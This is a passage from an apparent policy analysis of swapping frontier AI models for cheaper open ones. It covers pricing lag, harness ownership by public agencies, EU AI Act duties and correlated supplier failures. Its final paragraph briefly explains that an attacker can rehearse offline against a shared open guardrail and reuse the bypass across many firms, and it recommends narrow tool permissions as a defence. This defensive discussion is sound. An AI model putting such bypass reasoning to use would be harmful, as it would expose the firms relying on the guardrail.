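The lag limits how long a frontier laboratory can charge extra for a given ability. If buyers switched as soon as an open model caught up, the premium would last a little over four months. In practice, they need time to test the new model and adapt a harness. If that takes three months, the premium lasts more than seven months. Fixed costs and lock-in therefore help keep frontier prices up, and shared tests and harnesses would bring those prices down faster.

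Some evidence suggests that the premium is already limited. Nolan reports that Claude Fable 5, then widely considered the most advanced model on sale, accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Ramp's Kharazian takes this to mean that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. An investor quoted by Axios expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. But Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra still accounted for 69.5% of the spending in Ramp's October data, up slightly from September.

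The laboratories have responded by cutting prices. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5, Mills reports. The laboratories are competing with each other as well as with open models. A financial adviser quoted by Euronext expected a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic as each tried to reach the stock market first. Lower prices may increase total spending. Citadel Securities has found that when tokens get cheaper, use grows enough to raise spending overall, although the rise in October was small.

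If the trends in Mozilla's report continued, the lag would disappear in about 11 months, because the task length that open models can handle has doubled every 3.9 months. This seems unlikely if open models improve partly by learning from closed ones. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US government had accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable. Beijing rejects such accusations as groundless. If the accusations are true, open models would probably improve more slowly as they approached the frontier, and their progress would depend on how well the developers of closed models prevent copying.

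### Owning the harness instead of the model

For a public body, the main attraction of substitution may be control. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested a shared harness that brought ten models' refusal rates closer together. They argue that a regulator can own the policy code, the list of approved sources, the response format and the tests, and audit them again at every release, which it cannot do with a vendor's weights.

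An agency that depends on a foreign model risks losing access to it. The US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national-security grounds, according to Nolan. An agency abroad that relied on that model would have needed a substitute at once, and switching would have been much easier if it had already tested its harness with a second model. An agency that runs its own copy of an open model is safer still, because it can keep the same version for years and rerun a disputed decision when a citizen appeals.

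A body that controls its harness still has to test each replacement model on cases that need judgement, and a small council faces the same fixed costs as a small shop. Access to the weights also does not reveal how a model came to behave as it does. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, has trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

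An agency would still depend on hardware suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The agency can't become independent of every supplier, so its realistic aim is to be able to replace any one of them.

### Legal responsibility for an assembled system

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use from a cheap model and a harness can be both, because the Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for itself.

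The heaviest duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. Refunds and laptop budgets are not normally in this class, though an attendance agent that monitors workers might be. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

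A deployer that replaces the model in a high-risk system can become a provider if the change is a substantial modification. Substantial modifications include changes that were not foreseen in the original assessment and that affect compliance. Replacing the frontier model in a purchased recruitment system with a cheap one could well count. A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, even if it leaves the software unchanged.

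A company that builds on open components may also get less help from their makers. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, but it exempts models released under free and open-source licences, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act also requires component suppliers to agree in writing to assist the provider of a high-risk system, but it exempts makers of free open-source tools. An organisation that assembles everything itself can therefore receive the least documentation even though it has the most duties.

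The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. An organisation therefore needs to check which date applies to its system. For lower-risk work, responsibility depends mainly on contracts and ordinary law. For example, a shop that wrongly refuses a refund still owes the customer the money, whichever model it used.

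### When many firms fail together

Suppose 100 clinics use agents to book appointments, and each agent is out of service one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent is down each day, and six or more are down on only about one day in 2,000. If all the agents depend on the same model at the same host, they all go down at once on one day in a hundred. Each clinic's average loss is the same, but patients can't book at a neighbouring clinic instead, and any shared emergency staff will be overwhelmed.

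Many businesses already rely on the same AI suppliers. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that Claude's users had frequent outages and hit usage limits in the spring, after demand grew much faster than Anthropic had planned for. Adding a cheap model from another supplier can spread this risk, but only if the harness can run without the first supplier. A cascade that escalates to a single frontier model needs a rule for when that model is unavailable, such as holding the case for a person.

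The market for open models is concentrated too. Chinese models account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, and Kimi alone accounts for 61%. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open models and decided against it. Fortune quotes the US Treasury Secretary warning of more sanctions to protect American intellectual property. A later ban could force many companies to switch within the same few weeks, and the remaining hosts might not have enough capacity for them. A company that depends on one of these models should therefore test a replacement in advance.

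Shared controls can fail in the same way everywhere they are used. If 1,000 small firms use one free guardrail, an attacker who finds a way past it can try the same method on all of them. The attacker can also practise on a private copy of the guardrail and of any open model behind it, without triggering an alarm. The guardrail may still be much better than anything those firms could build alone. They can limit the damage by sharing the software but setting narrow permissions for their own work. For example, if a firm's refund tool can pay only the original customer, an attack that gets past the shared guardrail still cannot use the tool to pay a stranger.
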